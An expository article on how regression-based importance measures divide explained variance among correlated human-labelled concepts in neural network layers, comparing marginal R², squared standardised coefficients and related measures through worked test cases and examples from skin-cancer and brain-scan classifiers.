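# Regression-based importance measures for correlated human concepts in neural network layers

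## Regressing a layer on human concepts

Regression-based importance measures estimate which human-defined properties of the input a neural network layer encodes, and how strongly. An auditor records the layer's outputs on a set of examples, uses ordinary linear regression to predict them from labels for those properties (such as a patient's sex, a scanner setting, or the presence of a ruler in the photograph), and assigns each property a share of the variance that the regression explains. The properties usually correlate with each other, so there is more than one way to divide the explained variance among them.

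Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, trained a network to tell regular binge drinkers from people who never binge, using brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It may have detected an effect of heavy drinking on the brain, or it may have learned to recognise a person's sex, which would also beat chance because sex correlated with binge drinking at about 0.23 in this sample. Sex also correlates with other recorded variables, such as income and body-mass index. The researchers had labels for 30 such variables, including the position of the scanner table, and wanted to know which of them the network's layers encoded.

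They ran a similar audit on a skin-cancer classifier. In the photographs, from the public ISIC 2019 benchmark, rulers appear somewhat more often beside melanomas than beside other lesions (a correlation of 0.18), and a reddish colour is associated with harmless moles (0.22). Earlier studies had found skin-cancer models relying on ink markings and plasters instead of the lesion, so this classifier might plausibly rely on such correlations too.

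Labels in image collections routinely correlate. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher measured correlations between labels such as bill shape and belly colour in a standard set of bird photographs. Of the 5,095 pairs of labels they compared, 815 correlated at 0.2 or more, and 119 of those at 0.6 or more.

### The full model

A *concept* is a variable that a human has defined and for which every example has a label, such as age or the presence of a ruler. The labelled examples form the *auditing dataset*, and the network must not have trained on them. The skin-cancer audit used 2,459 photographs, the binge-drinking audit 1,246 participants. Running the network on the auditing dataset and recording every unit of one layer gives the *layer activations*, a matrix H with one row per example and one column per unit. The labels go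 into a second matrix, C, with one row per example and one column per concept. The *full model* is the linear regression of the layer activations on all the concepts together:

H = CW + E

W contains one coefficient for each concept-unit pair, and E contains the variation in the units' activations that the concepts don't explain. The equation is equivalent to a separate regression for each unit, using the same concepts as predictors.

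Rane and colleagues also add a column to C for the outcome the network predicts, such as the diagnosis or the drinking category. There is no label for the actual trace of alcohol in the brain, so they use the outcome as the nearest available stand-in. Without this column, the regression could wrongly attribute importance to a concept that merely correlates with the outcome.

### How this differs from a linear probe

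Most research on what layers encode runs the regression in the opposite direction. A *linear probe* is a linear model that predicts a concept from the layer activations. If it predicts well, the researcher concludes that the layer contains information about the concept. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, borrow names for the two directions from neuroscience. A decoder predicts features from activations, while an encoder, such as the full model, predicts activations from features. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes the same distinction and traces both approaches to neuroscience.

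Ivanova and colleagues point out that a decoder can succeed while ignoring every other source of variance in the layer. An encoder measures how much of the layer's variance the features account for. For one unit and one concept, both give the same R², which is the squared correlation. With many units, the two can differ greatly. If one unit in a hundred matches the ruler label exactly and the other 99 are unrelated to it, a decoder will predict the label perfectly, yet the label accounts for 1 per cent of the layer's variance (with all units on the same scale). If instead each of the hundred units correlates with the label at 0.1 and is otherwise independent noise, the label still accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, but a decoder can average much of the noise away and reach an R² of about 0.5.

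The choice between a decoder and an encoder depends on the purpose. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, describe decoders as a way to find out whether information is present in a format the decoder can exploit, which is often what a researcher wants to know. For comparing sets of features, Ivanova and colleagues prefer an encoder. If two sets are equally decodable, the one that explains more variance is probably closer to what the layer represents.

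Rane and colleagues also object that researchers fit probes to one concept at a time. If income and sex are correlated, a probe for income can score well on a layer that encodes only sex. Reversing the regression does not fix this by itself, because regressing the layer on income alone has the same weakness. To estimate the coefficient of one concept while holding the other fixed, an auditor has to include both as predictors.

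### R² for a unit and for a layer

For a single unit, R² is the share of the unit's variance that the regression explains:

R²ⱼ = 1 − Var(eⱼ) / Var(hⱼ)

where hⱼ is the unit's column in H and eⱼ the matching column in E. The R² of a layer is the plain average of these values over its units. Before fitting anything, Rane and colleagues rescale every unit and every concept to mean zero and variance one, so that each unit brings the same amount of variance to the total.

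This rescaling can substantially change how much importance each concept receives. Take a layer with two units, one of variance 9 that depends only on concept A and one of variance 1 that depends only on concept B, with A and B uncorrelated. If the auditor pools the raw variance, A explains 90% of it and B 10%. If the auditor standardises the units first, each concept explains 50%, although the network is the same. The documentation page *sklearn.metrics.r2 score* for scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, lists both a variance-weighted average over outputs and a uniform average, which is the default.

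A decent argument for standardising is that it makes the variance shares independent of each unit's scale. In a network with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged), multiplying one unit's activations by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten does not change the function the network computes. This rescaling would change the raw variance shares a lot but would not affect the standardised ones. The drawback is that a unit that barely varies counts as much as the one that varies most, and a unit that never varies has an undefined R² and must be excluded.

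Standardising doesn't correct for redundancy either. If nine of ten units carry copies of A and the tenth carries B, the split between A and B is again 90/10. A concept counts once for every unit that carries it, whether or not later layers use the copies.

In trained networks, concepts account for very unequal amounts of variance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on strings of 32 bits to output two features separately. The easy feature was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. Although the features were independent and the networks learned both perfectly, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They pooled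 raw variance across units, so standardising might have shrunk the gap somewhat, but only the part that came from differences in scale between units. Rescaling a unit that carries both features doesn't change their proportions within it.

R² depends on the auditing dataset as well as on the network. For example, a unit's activation might rise by 2 when a ruler is present and otherwise vary with variance 1. Rulers appear in about 1 per cent of the ISIC photographs, so the ruler explains about 4 per cent of the unit's variance there. In a dataset where half the photographs had rulers, it would explain 50 per cent, even though the unit responds to a ruler in the same way in both datasets.

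Small datasets also inflate the figure. With 500 examples, 30 concepts unrelated to a unit will still explain about 6 per cent of its variance on average if the auditor fits and scores the regression on the same examples. Lampinen and colleagues avoid this by fitting on one set and scoring on another.

R² for a hidden layer tends to be low. When Rane and colleagues measured it in the skin-cancer network with their method, ICON, nine diagnoses and nine image artefacts together left about 80 per cent or more of the variance of every hidden layer unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance will come from concepts that nobody labelled, and some from labelled concepts that the layer encodes nonlinearly, which a linear regression can only partly capture. Rane and colleagues do not yet have a way to tell the two apart.

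### Two correlated concepts

The disagreement between importance measures already appears with one unit and two concepts. Write the unit as

h = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + e

with h, c₁ and c₂ all of variance 1 and a correlation of ρ between the two concepts. The noise e is uncorrelated with both. Taking the variance of β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ gives the explained part, and since h has variance 1 this is also R²:

R² = β₁² + β₂² + 2β₁β₂ρ

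The two squares are easy to assign, since each contains only one concept's coefficient. The cross term contains both coefficients and appears only when the concepts are correlated. With β₁ = 0.6, β₂ = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, for example, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16, the cross term is 0.24, and R² is 0.76. There is no obvious way to divide the cross term, nearly a third of the explained variance, between the concepts. If only one coefficient is negative and ρ is positive, the cross term is negative and the two concepts together explain less than the sum of the squares.

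Collecting more data does not help with this. The regression determines the coefficients themselves perfectly well as long as neither concept is an exact copy of the other, and a larger sample would pin down the 0.24 more precisely. It would still not tell the auditor whose 0.24 it is. That takes a convention, and the four measures in common use are four different conventions. Marginal R² is the R² of a regression on one concept alone. A squared standardised coefficient is simply β₁² or β₂². The drop in R² is what the full model loses when the auditor removes a concept from it. The LMG share, named after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold and identical to the Shapley value of R², is a concept's gain in R² averaged over every order in which the concepts could enter the regression. For two concepts, all of them have short formulas:

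| Measure | Credit to c₁ | c₁ in the example | c₂ in the example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal R² | β₁² + 2β₁β₂ρ + β₂²ρ² | 0.64 | 0.49 | 1.13 |
| Squared standardised coefficient | β₁² | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Drop in R² | β₁²(1 − ρ²) | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| LMG share | β₁² + β₁β₂ρ + ½(β₂² − β₁²)ρ² | 0.455 | 0.305 | 0.76 |

Marginal R² includes the whole cross term in both concepts' scores, so it counts the term twice. The squared coefficient and the drop in R² both leave it out. LMG splits it equally between the concepts, which is why only the LMG column adds up to 0.76. Every formula except the squared coefficient also contains a term in ρ², which adds part of c₂'s squared coefficient to c₁'s score, subtracts part of c₁'s own, or does both. The ρ² term can affect the scores even when the cross term is zero.

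When ρ = 0, the credit to c₁ is β₁² in every row of the table. The four measures therefore agree, and each measure's scores sum to R². The same holds for any number of mutually uncorrelated concepts.

The formula for R² applies to each unit in a layer, and the layer's R² is the average of the results. This average can hide the effect of correlation between concepts. Suppose that one unit has coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 on two concepts, and another has 0.5 and −0.5. Their cross terms cancel, so the layer's R² is the same as if the concepts were uncorrelated, however strongly they correlate.

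Statisticians have argued about how to divide R² since at least the 1960s. In *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* (2007), Grömping traced the discussion to a 1960 proposal by Hoffman, which multiplies each standardised coefficient by the matching correlation. The products add up to R², but most authors rejected the idea because some of them can be negative. By 1968 there were enough rival measures for Darlington to write an overview. In *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Grömping still found no convincing theoretical basis for any of the measures, though she thought some of them useful for a crude assessment where a good theory of the subject matter is lacking. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) addresses the old objection that Shapley shares can be large for inputs that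 have no effect. Little of this work reached the people who study neural networks, according to Rane and colleagues, who compared the four measures on the layers of trained networks in August 2026.

### Four test cases

The differences are easier to see in constructed examples than in a real layer. Each example below has a single unit h, and all variables have variance 1. The coefficients and correlations are exact, so there is no sampling error.

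| Case | Unit | Correlations | R² of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | h = 0.8A + noise | A and B: 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Near-duplicate | h = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise | A and B: 0.95 | 0.975 |
| Opposing | h = 0.8A − 0.48B + noise | A and B: 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Composite bystander | h = 0.5A + 0.5B + noise | A and B: 0; Z with each: 0.6 | 0.50 |

A *bystander concept* is one that the layer does not depend on but that correlates with one it does depend on. In the first case, B is the bystander, because its coefficient is zero and any credit it receives comes from its correlation with A. Income would be a bystander in the binge-drinking network if the layer carried information only about sex. Heidemann and colleagues deliberately created an extreme case by training networks to recognise shapes in generated images where a torus and an icosphere (a many-sided ball) always appeared together or not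 at all. On new images where the two shapes appeared independently, the networks judged the presence of a torus correctly 99.5 per cent of the time and of an icosphere 43.1 per cent of the time. They had apparently learned to recognise the torus and used it to judge whether either shape was present.

In the near-duplicate case, the unit depends equally on two concepts that are hard to tell apart in the data, such as a blue forehead and a blue crown among the bird labels. The cross term in this case is 0.475, almost half of what the regression explains, so the choice of convention has a large effect.

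In the opposing case, the unit responds to A and is damped by B, although A and B tend to occur together. For example, a traffic-sign network might have a unit that is active for a red border but less active when the middle of the sign is white. The cross term is −0.46. B's coefficient of −0.48 is minus the product of 0.8 and 0.6, chosen so that B's own contribution to the unit exactly offsets the association that B gets from A.

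The composite bystander case adds a third concept, Z. Like B in the bystander case, Z is absent from the unit, but it correlates with two concepts that are present, A and B. In a skin-cancer dataset, for example, A might be blur, B glare, and Z a label for poor image quality, with the unit responding to blur and glare separately. A and B together account for 72 per cent of the variance of Z, and they contribute equally to both Z and h.

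## Marginal R-squared: each concept on its own

Marginal R² scores each concept in the simplest way, with a regression on that concept alone. For a single unit it is the squared correlation with the concept, and for a layer it is the average of the squared correlations over the units. An auditor with 30 concepts runs 30 small regressions and doesn't need to fit the full model.

For two concepts, the score follows from the equation for the unit, h = β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + e. All the variables have variance 1, so the correlation between h and c₁ is the same as their covariance. The first term adds β₁ to it, the second adds β₂ times the correlation between the concepts, and the noise adds nothing:

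corr(h, c₁) = β₁ + ρβ₂

marginal R² of c₁ = (β₁ + ρβ₂)² = β₁² + 2β₁β₂ρ + β₂²ρ²

Grömping derived the same expression in 2007. With more than two concepts, the correlation is c₁'s own coefficient plus, for each other concept, its coefficient times its correlation with c₁.

Marginal R² measures how much of the layer someone could predict from one concept if they knew nothing else about the example. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, similarly define marginal importance as the improvement over a model that always predicts the same constant. In an example from the web tutorial *Measuring the Importance of Variables in Multiple Regression*, letters of recommendation correlate at 0.35 with a student's later college grades, which is a marginal R² of about 0.12. The letters add almost nothing once the college knows the applicant's school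 grades and SAT score, but the 0.12 is still correct for a college that has only the letters.

### Scores on the test cases

| Case | Marginal R² of each concept | Sum | R² of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A 0.64, B 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Near-duplicate | A 0.95, B 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.975 |
| Opposing | A 0.26, B 0 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Composite bystander | A 0.25, B 0.25, Z 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

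In the near-duplicate case, each concept on its own predicts 95 per cent of the unit's variance. Both scores are right, but they cover mostly the same variance, so their sum is nearly twice what the full model explains. This happens in trained networks too. In *Concept attribution*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and then measured the shape of each digit. The network's output correlated at 0.84 with eccentricity (how far a shape departs from a circle) and at −0.96 with the length of the outline. Squaring these gives marginal R² values of 0.71 and 0.92, which add up to 1.63. A regression can explain at most all of the output's variance, so the two scores must count at least 0.63 of it twice.

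Averaging over a layer doesn't remove the double counting, even when the cross terms cancel. They cancel in the earlier layer, where the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.5 on one unit and 0.5 and −0.5 on the other. If the concepts correlate at 0.6, the full model explains 80 per cent of the variance in the first unit and 20 per cent in the second, for a layer R² of 0.50. Each concept has a marginal R² of 0.64 on the first unit and 0.04 on the second, which averages to 0.34, so the two scores sum to 0.68 rather than 0.50. The excess comes from the ρ² term, which is positive whatever the signs of the coefficients.

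The bystander case shows a different problem. B scores 0.23 even though its coefficient is zero. Setting β₁ to zero in the formula leaves ρ²β₂², so a bystander's score is always ρ² times that of the concept that drives the unit. If every unit in a layer depends only on A, the same ratio holds for the whole layer. The effect is small when the correlation is weak. For example, sex and the drinking label have a correlation of 0.23, so in a layer of the binge-drinking network that encoded only sex, the drinking label would score about 5 per cent as much as sex. At a correlation of 0.6 or more, which 119 pairs of the bird labels had, the bystander scores at least 36 per cent as much as the driving concept.

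Marginal R² still ranks a single driver above a correlated bystander, because ρ² is below 1, but a bystander can outrank the drivers when there are several. In the composite case, Z has a correlation of 0.6 with the unit (0.5 × 0.6 from A and the same from B), while A and B each correlate with it at only 0.5. Z therefore ranks first, although the unit doesn't depend on it. The more drivers a bystander correlates with, the weaker the individual correlations need to be. Suppose a unit depends on four uncorrelated concepts with coefficients of 0.4, so that each has a marginal R² of 0.16. A fifth concept that correlates with each of the four at 0.25 would also have a marginal R² of 0.16, and with correlations of 0.4 it would reach 0.41. Broad labels such as image quality or general health seem especially likely to cause this problem, because they summarise many narrower properties.

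In the opposing case, the scores sum to less than the R² of the full model. B's marginal R² is zero because its own effect cancels the association it gets from A. A's correlation with the unit also falls, to 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.48, or 0.51, so A scores 0.26. Adding B, which statisticians would call a suppressor, to a regression that already contains A raises R² from 0.26 to 0.41.

In her 2015 review, Grömping lists inclusion as a requirement, meaning that a variable with a nonzero coefficient should receive a nonzero share. She notes that the squared correlation can violate it under special circumstances. For B's share to be exactly zero, its coefficient has to be −ρ times A's, and for a layer this would have to hold in every unit. But partial masking occurs whenever two positively correlated concepts push a unit in opposite directions.

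Masking makes marginal R² risky as a first filter. An auditor who keeps only the concepts with high marginal scores would discard B here. A later regression on the remaining concepts would estimate A's coefficient as 0.51 instead of 0.8, and its output would not show that a concept was missing.

### The case for ignoring the other concepts

In his 1968 overview, Darlington called the raw correlation a variable's "validity", the word psychologists use for the correlation between a test and the outcome it should predict. According to Grömping, Darlington saw it as a benefit that the measure does not depend on which other variables are in the model.

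This is an advantage for an audit, because the list of concepts depends partly on which labels happen to exist. Two teams who audit the same layer on the same photographs, one with nine concepts and the other with thirty, will get the same marginal R² for rulers. Any score based on the full model can change when somebody adds a concept. A marginal regression also needs only one label per example, whereas the full model needs all of them (or some way to fill the gaps). Labels are often missing. When Rane and colleagues wanted to test eight concepts together on a network that predicts age from brain scans, only 3,738 of the 5,000 participants in the auditing dataset had all eight labels.

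Marginal scores lose this advantage if the auditor rescales them to sum to 1, as Rane and colleagues did to put different methods on one scale. In the bystander case, A would get 74 per cent of the total. If the auditor then added nine more bystanders like B, A's share would fall to 22 per cent even though the layer hadn't changed. Unscaled marginal scores don't change when other concepts are added, but they are harder to compare with scores from other methods.

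Marginal R² is also precise when concepts correlate strongly. The standard error of the coefficient in a one-concept regression is roughly √((1 − r²)/n), where r is the correlation between the concept and the unit and n is the number of examples. The correlation between concepts affects this error only through r. Suppose a unit has a coefficient of 0.2 on each of two concepts that correlate at 0.95. With 500 examples, regressing the unit on the first concept alone gives a coefficient of 0.39 with a standard error of 0.04. In the full model, the coefficient is 0.2 with a standard error of 0.13, so a single audit could easily rank one concept well above the other by chance.

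Precision only helps if the auditor is estimating the right quantity, though. In the bystander case, a larger auditing dataset would bring the estimate of B's score closer to 0.23, which is the right answer for some purposes. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen recommend marginal importance for screening variables, for judging what a cheap measurement predicts by itself, and for finding proxies when the full set of variables is unavailable. A score that credits proxies would suit an auditor who asks which recorded variables could stand in for sex, but not one who asks what the layer depends on.

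Marginal R-squared is safest when the concepts don't correlate. Lampinen and colleagues, who trained networks on easy and hard features, scored each feature with a regression on that feature alone. They warned that this could in principle "overcount" variance, and avoided the problem by making the features statistically independent. With real photographs, an auditor can sometimes approximate independence by choosing a subset in which two concepts don't correlate. Doing this for thirty concepts at once would probably leave very few examples.

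### Comparison with linear probes

For a single unit and a continuous concept, a linear probe's R² equals the marginal R², apart from any loss from scoring the probe on held-out data. For categorical concepts, the usual probe scores differ from the marginal R² even for a single unit. Rane and colleagues, for example, score those probes by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between the predictions and the labels beyond chance.

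On wider layers, the two measures combine the units differently. Let r₁ to rₚ be the correlations of a concept with each of p units, r the column of these correlations, and S the matrix of correlations among the units themselves. Then

marginal R² = (r₁² + … + rₚ²) / p

probe R² = rᵀS⁻¹r

Marginal R² is the average of the R² values obtained by predicting the concept from each unit separately. The probe uses the weighted combination of units that best predicts the concept, with S⁻¹ adjusting for correlation between the units. If the units are uncorrelated, the probe's R² is p times the marginal R². The two scores are equal when all the units are copies of one another, because the extra copies don't improve the probe's prediction. With enough data, the probe's R² is never lower than the marginal R², since the best combination predicts the concept at least as well as the best single unit.

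The two can also rank different concepts first. For example, suppose a layer has ten units and concepts A and B are uncorrelated. Nine units correlate with A at 0.7 and otherwise contain independent noise, and the tenth is an exact copy of B.

| Concept | Where the layer carries it | Marginal R² | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nine noisy units | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| B | One exact unit | 0.10 | 1.00 |

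The layer is mostly about A as measured by marginal R², but the probe decodes both concepts, and B slightly better. The probe is more relevant if the auditor wants to know whether a later layer could use B. Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that, in brains, linear decodability indicates that a downstream neuron could read out the information, provided it receives input from enough of the pattern. One clean unit is enough for such a readout. But the probe score doesn't measure how much of the layer each concept takes up, which is a tenth for B and more than four times as much for A.

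Trained networks show gaps of this kind. In the network that learned an easy and a hard feature, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (*Representation biases*, 2025) found that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the last hidden layer's variance and the hard one only around 5 per cent, yet a linear output layer read both from those activations without error. Most units responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to have more of their variance explained by the easy one, so an auditor who labelled each unit with its top-scoring concept could easily overlook the hard feature.

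If a layer depends on concept A and not on B, a probe's R² for B is ρ² times its R² for A, the same ratio as with marginal R². In simulations by Rane and colleagues, both measures gave irrelevant concepts much more credit as the correlations grew. Probes also double count. On the handwritten zeros and ones, Graziani and colleagues fitted probes for eccentricity and for the length of the outline, and both reached an R² of 0.91. The directions the probes found in the layer were 174 degrees apart, almost exactly opposite, so both scores came from nearly the same pattern of activity.

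A probe that reads several units together can predict a masked concept better than any one of them does alone. Suppose a layer contains the unit from the opposing case and a second unit that is an exact copy of A. The first unit is uncorrelated with B, so B's marginal R² there is zero. On the second unit it is 0.36, because A and B are correlated, and the average is 0.18. A probe can use the second unit to remove A's contribution from the first, which leaves a noisy version of B. The probe's R² for B is 0.49, compared with 0.36 from the second unit alone.

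A drawback of combining units is that the probe has to estimate a weight for each one. Graziani and colleagues fitted probes for properties of cell nuclei on 300 patches of breast tissue. In the first convolutional layer, with 64 values per patch, the R² was 0.34 for nuclear area and 0.24 for contrast. Adjusting for the number of predictors lowered these to 0.16 and 0.04. In the later layers, the activations had far more dimensions than there were patches, so the adjustment was no longer valid. They also tried ridge regression, which penalises large weights, to limit overfitting. Marginal R² avoids this problem because each regression has a single predictor, however wide the layer is.

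## Standardised coefficients: each concept with the others held fixed

In the full model, each concept has one standardised coefficient per unit. For a layer with p units, Rane and colleagues score concept k by the average of the squares:

score of concept k = (Wₖ₁² + … + Wₖₚ²) / p

Each coefficient is the change in a unit, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the concept while the other concepts stay the same. It equals the raw-unit coefficient multiplied by the concept's standard deviation and divided by the unit's, so it is the same whether the labels record age in years or in months. Squaring stops positive and negative coefficients from cancelling across units. It also lets the score be read as variance, because β² is the variance of the term βc in the regression.

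### What "held fixed" means

An auditing dataset rarely contains two examples that differ in one concept and agree on the other 29, so the regression can't simply compare such pairs. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after three econometricians, explains what it does instead. The coefficient of a concept in the full model is exactly what an auditor would get from two smaller regressions:

1. Regress the concept on all the other concepts and keep the residuals, which are the part of the concept that the others do not predict.
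2. Regress the unit on those residuals alone. The slope is the coefficient.

The theorem follows from the algebra of least squares, so it holds however the data are distributed. The British statistician Udny Yule published an early form of it in 1907.

With two concepts, the residual of c₁ is c₁ − ρc₂, which has a variance of 1 − ρ². If r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the unit with the two concepts, the slope is

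β₁ = (r₁ − ρr₂) / (1 − ρ²)

In the bystander case, the unit correlates with B at 0.48 and with A at 0.8, and the two concepts correlate at 0.6. B's coefficient is (0.48 − 0.6 × 0.8) / 0.64 = 0, so B predicts the unit only through its overlap with A. In the opposing case, the unit's correlation with B is zero and its correlation with A is 0.512. B's coefficient is (0 − 0.6 × 0.512) / 0.64 = −0.48, so the full model recovers an effect that the marginal regression missed.

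| Case | Squared coefficient of each concept | Sum | R² of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A 0.64, B 0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Near-duplicate | A 0.25, B 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.975 |
| Opposing | A 0.64, B 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Composite bystander | A 0.25, B 0.25, Z 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both bystanders score zero, including Z, which had the highest marginal R² in its case. Squared coefficients always give zero importance to a concept whose coefficient in the full model is zero, a property statisticians call *exclusion*. Whether an importance measure should have this property is disputed.

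The protection depends on the list of concepts. If the auditor has no label for A, then B's coefficient in the bystander case becomes 0.48 and its score 0.23, the same as its marginal R². A poor label for A causes a milder version of the same problem. If the recorded label correlates at only 0.9 with the true A because annotators make mistakes, B scores 0.02 instead of zero, which hardly matters. But if B also correlates with the true A at 0.95 rather than 0.6, B scores 0.29 and the label for A only 0.07. B is then a better measure of A than the label is, and the regression cannot show that the unit responds to the true A rather than to B.

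### Why the scores don't add up

The squared coefficients leave out the cross terms of R², so they sum to R² only when these cancel or are zero. Zuber and Strimmer give the general formula in *High-dimensional regression and variable selection using CAR scores* (2010). Let r be the column of correlations between the concepts and the unit, and P the matrix of correlations among the concepts. Then

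R² = rᵀP⁻¹r

sum of squared coefficients = rᵀP⁻²r

The two are equal when the concepts are uncorrelated, since P is then the identity matrix. Otherwise the second inverse gives extra weight to combinations of concepts that hardly vary in the data. For example, a unit h = 2A − 2B + noise, with A and B correlated at 0.95, depends on the small difference between two nearly identical concepts. R² is 0.40, yet each concept's squared coefficient is 4. A squared coefficient is therefore not a share of the unit's variance in the ordinary sense, even if the auditor later rescales it.

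In practice, the squared coefficients often add up to less than the total variance. In *Importance measures with dependent inputs*, Clouvel, Iooss and Chabridon (2025) regressed a model's calculation of how many neutrons reach a nuclear reactor's vessel on the power of 25 fuel assemblies. The squared coefficients added up to only 75 per cent of the variance. Much of the remaining quarter is probably shared variance, because the assemblies most strongly correlated with the three top scorers did better under measures that divide up the shared part than by their squared coefficients.

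### How correlation inflates the error

So far the coefficients have been exact. An auditor has to estimate them from a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and correlation between concepts makes the estimates less precise.

The size of the effect follows from the two-step regression. In a regression on a single predictor, the variance of the estimated slope is σ²/(nv), where σ² is the variance of the noise, n the number of examples and v the variance of the predictor. For concept j, the predictor in the second step is the residual from the first, and its variance is 1 − Rⱼ², where Rⱼ² measures how well the other concepts predict concept j. So

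Var(bⱼ) = σ² / (n(1 − Rⱼ²))

The factor 1/(1 − Rⱼ²) is the *variance inflation factor*. It equals 1 for a concept that the others do not predict at all. With two concepts, Rⱼ² is ρ², so the factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and about 10 at 0.95. At 0.95, an auditor therefore needs about ten times as many examples to estimate the coefficients as precisely as if the concepts were uncorrelated.

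Collinearity can be hard to spot from pairwise correlations when there are many concepts. In the UK Biobank data, the date of the scan and the position of the scanner table correlate at about 0.5, which by itself would give a variance inflation factor of only 1.3. But a concept that correlates at just 0.3 with each of ten others that are uncorrelated with one another has an Rⱼ² of 0.9 and a factor of 10. It's better to compute the factor for each concept than to look for large entries in the correlation matrix.

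When two concepts are near-duplicates, a sample that makes one coefficient too high usually makes the other too low, because the data determine their sum much more precisely than their difference. *Estimable group effects for strongly correlated variables in linear models* (2017) builds on this by estimating the average effect of a group of correlated variables, even when the individual effects are very hard to estimate. In the earlier example with two coefficients of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.95, each coefficient had a standard error of 0.13, but the standard error of their average is only 0.02. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the unit depends on the pair, but can say very little about how that dependence divides between the two concepts.

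### Squaring turns error into importance

The errors in the coefficients are as likely to be positive as negative, so they average out over many samples. Their squares don't. For any estimate b of a true coefficient β that is right on average,

E[b²] = β² + Var(b)

A concept with no effect has an expected score of Var(b) instead of zero. Averaging over the layer doesn't remove this bias, because every unit contributes a positive amount. With thousands of units, the average may be very stable but still too high.

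Suppose the concepts explain 20 per cent of the variance of each unit in a layer, and the auditing dataset has 500 examples. An irrelevant concept that is uncorrelated with the others will score about 0.8/500, or 0.0016. If it instead has a correlation of 0.95 with one other concept, it will score about 0.016. A concept with a real coefficient of 0.1 in every unit and no correlation with the others has an expected score of about 0.012, so it would rank below the correlated irrelevant concept.

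This bias may partly explain why, in simulations by Rane and colleagues, regression coefficients assigned irrelevant concepts three to seven times as much importance as ICON did, even when those concepts correlated with nothing. The exclusion property holds for the true coefficients, but a finite auditing dataset provides only estimates of them.

Two fairly simple methods remove most of the bias. One is to subtract the squared standard error from each squared coefficient before averaging over units. The other is to split the examples into two halves, fit the full model on each, and multiply the two estimates of each coefficient instead of squaring one. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product is right on average. Both methods can give slightly negative scores for irrelevant concepts, because an unbiased estimate of zero should sometimes fall below zero. Neither makes the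 coefficients more precise, so near-duplicate concepts remain hard to rank.

### Ridge regression

Ridge regression makes the coefficients more precise but introduces a different bias. It adds a penalty to the mean squared error, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. In terms of the correlations, the coefficients become (P + λI)⁻¹r instead of P⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix.

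The penalty shrinks poorly determined combinations of concepts most. For two concepts that correlate at 0.95, with λ = 0.1, it reduces the sum of the coefficients by 5 per cent and their difference by 67 per cent. The sampling variance of each coefficient falls to about an eighth of its former value. In the four test cases, the same penalty gives the following scores, again without sampling error:

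| Case | Ordinary squared coefficients | Ridge, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | A 0.64, B 0 | A 0.49, B 0.003 |
| Near-duplicate | A 0.25, B 0.25 | A 0.23, B 0.23 |
| Opposing | A 0.64, B 0.23 | A 0.44, B 0.13 |
| Composite bystander | A 0.25, B 0.25, Z 0 | A 0.15, B 0.15, Z 0.015 |

Ridge handles the near-duplicates well because the unit depends on them equally, so shrinking the difference between their coefficients does no harm. In the bystander case, however, ridge gives B a positive score, which violates exclusion. The violation grows with the correlation. If A and B correlated at 0.95 instead of 0.6, A would score 0.26 and B 0.06. Unfortunately, high correlation is also when an auditor has most reason to use ridge.

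As λ grows, the coefficients become proportional to the correlations, and their ranking approaches the ranking by marginal R². In the composite case, Z ranks above A and B once λ exceeds 1.4. That is a heavy penalty, but an auditor who tunes λ for prediction might choose different values for different layers. Part of any change in a concept's score between layers would then come from the penalty.

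### Concepts with several categories

Some concepts, such as scan site, need more than one column. In the UK Biobank sample, about 70 per cent of participants were scanned in Cheadle, 15 per cent in Newcastle and 15 per cent in Reading. Rane and colleagues code such concepts "one-hot", with one column per category and a 1 for each example in that category. Three columns for three sites are redundant, because anyone not scanned in Cheadle or Newcastle must have been scanned in Reading. The usual solution is to drop one column, which makes that site the reference category. Each remaining coefficient then measures a difference from the reference site.

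The choice of reference changes the score. Suppose a unit is one standard deviation higher for scans from Reading than for scans from the other two sites, which do not differ. Adding the squared standardised coefficients over the two remaining columns gives:

| Reference site | First column | Second column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheadle | Newcastle 0 | Reading 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Newcastle | Cheadle 0 | Reading 0.13 | 0.13 |
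| Reading | Cheadle 0.21 | Newcastle 0.13 | 0.34 |

The site explains 13 per cent of the unit's variance in all three codings. With Reading as the reference, both other sites get a coefficient for their difference from Reading, and the sum omits the negative cross term that would correct for this. Keeping every column doesn't solve the problem either, because the coefficients are then no longer unique. Software that picks the smallest ones would split the effect of a two-category concept such as sex equally between its columns, which halves the sum of squares.

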